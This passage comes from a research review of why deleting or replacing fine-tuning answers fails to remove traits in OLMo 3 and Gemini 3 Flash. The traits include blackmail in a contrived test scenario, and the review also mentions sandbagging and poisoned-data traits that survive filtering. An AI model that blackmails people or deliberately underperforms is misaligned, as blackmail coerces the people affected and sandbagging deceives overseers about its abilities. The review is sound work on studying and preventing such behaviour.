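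The experimenters may have deleted documents from the wrong stage of training. A model could have learned a behavior from particular documents in mid-training, and deleting similar documents from a much smaller fine-tuning set would not undo that.

### Starting before mid-training

Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the tests on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. This model gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6% of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay" did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as in the main experiment, it acted as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors.

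For both-sides answers and validating feelings, deleting top-ranked training documents worked somewhat better than it had on the mid-trained model, especially when deleting the top 10% for validating feelings. The gap between training only on narrow data and training on everything was also larger. Both results suggest that mid-training was part of the reason deletion had failed.

It was only part of the reason, since deletion still worked less well than the experimenters expected. Some of the improvement may also be misleading. The retrained models that showed less of a behavior often gave fewer usable answers too, so deletion may have made them worse assistants instead of removing the behavior.

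Starting before mid-training also does not rule out earlier exposure to assistants, because pretraining text can contain conversations with chatbots and descriptions of how they behave. In a discussion of the study's title, one of the researchers agreed that the work does not address filtering pretraining data.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

A month before Rosser and Lee's post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a study of the same problem in Gemini. The team had good reason to look at fine-tuning data, because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretrained Gemini models given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) score much like the production models on safety tests. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

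Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The experimenters fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. They paired the prompts either with the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or with new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not with the original ones. Pretraining alone therefore does not determine these two traits, and the results with Kimi and GLM supported this conclusion. Distress depended more on the prompts than on which model had written the answers.

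Next, they looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or OLMo that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The table shows how changing the training data for the date prompts affected date confusion, and how changing it for the role-play prompts affected blackmail.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
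|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Present |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Still present |

Each group was enough to produce the trait, and replacing its answers with OLMo's was an effective way to prevent it, but deleting the group had almost no effect. Deletion probably leaves the model without examples of how to answer such prompts, so it generalizes from Gemini's other answers. OLMo's answers provide different examples. Similarly, Luo and colleagues changed abstention more by rewriting responses than by deleting them.

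When the experimenters mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail took fewer of Gemini's answers to produce. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, all involving refusals, was enough to raise the blackmail rate. Because a small part of the data can have this effect, blackmail is especially hard to remove by deletion.

The blackmail result is harder to interpret because OLMo may be too weak to notice the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash noticed it slightly less often after training on OLMo's answers. But it also blackmailed least often when it did notice, so lower ability cannot explain the whole difference.

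Replacing answers also has drawbacks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that training a model on answers from a different model can damage its abilities. A developer would also need a source of answers that don't show the unwanted trait.

### Brought out, or spread thinly

The two experiments help distinguish between two explanations that both predict deletion will fail. If fine-tuning only brings out existing behaviors, almost any data that makes the model an assistant should produce the behavior, whoever wrote the answers. If the behavior is instead spread thinly through the answers, fine-tuning on answers from a model that lacks the behavior should prevent it.

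An earlier paper, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), found that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a single kind of task, such as writing poems, can make it follow instructions in general. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training a model to show one behavior can bring out another that wasn't targeted. Both results support Rosser and Lee's suggestion that assistant behaviors come together as a persona, so training on enough of them brings out the rest.

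However, fine-tuning does more than select a persona. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding keeps improving with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. These results concern abilities, so they do not contradict the persona explanation for habits such as both-sides answers, but they are evidence against treating all fine-tuning as a change of style.

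For four of the seven behaviors, "brought out" fits the evidence best. The mid-trained model shows them once it gives proper answers, and training on narrow data also produces them. But Rosser and Lee did not vary which models wrote the answers, so thin spreading remains possible. For example, a lean toward the Chinese government's positions might come from QwQ and DeepSeek R1, both made by Chinese companies, even if the answers are about code. Training on the same coding problems with answers from other models would test this. One of the researchers praised that design in a reply to readers.

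*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests why there might be no examples responsible for a behavior. Training on a teacher's answers may move the student's weights as a whole toward the teacher's, bringing along behaviors that the text never expresses. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some traits that attackers plant through poisoned data also survive filtering. One reader proposed combining the two explanations, so that many faint features across the text point to a persona, which brings the behavior with it.

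Neither explanation accounts well for validating feelings. Fine-tuning seems to teach it, and obvious examples are rare, but deleting a tenth of the data did not reduce it. General warmth in many other answers might be enough to teach it, or mid-training might have taught part of it, which would be consistent with the better result from the earlier starting point. The rankings may also have missed the documents that teach it.

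### Too few deletions, or too weak a test

Deleting more documents would help if the rankings were right but more than a quarter of the data was responsible for the behavior. The long deletion curve for both-sides answers is evidence against this, because deleting the judge's choices did not beat deleting random documents at any size. Nobody has run that test for the other behaviors.

A ranking can also miss most of the responsible documents. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that predicts which bad behaviors a dataset will cause, then gives a classifier those predictions and the reasons for them. The predictions helped, but the classifier still missed most examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

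The measurements were also noisy. Under the variances assumed earlier, a test with one training run per condition and one answer to each of 100 questions would reliably detect only drops of at least about 23 percentage points in a behavior with a rate near 50%. About half of the small model's answers were unusable, so a change in its general quality could also hide a change in the behavior.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. If the rankings had moderate effects, most of the comparisons across six behaviors and four methods should have gone in the predicted direction, but targeted deletion often did worse than random deletion. Large, easily removable causes are therefore unlikely for most of these behaviors in this setup, but modest ones remain possible. Rosser and Lee describe their explanation as a hypothesis that needs further investigation. Retraining took most of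 the time and money in their short research sprint, and they tested a small LoRA version of one model.
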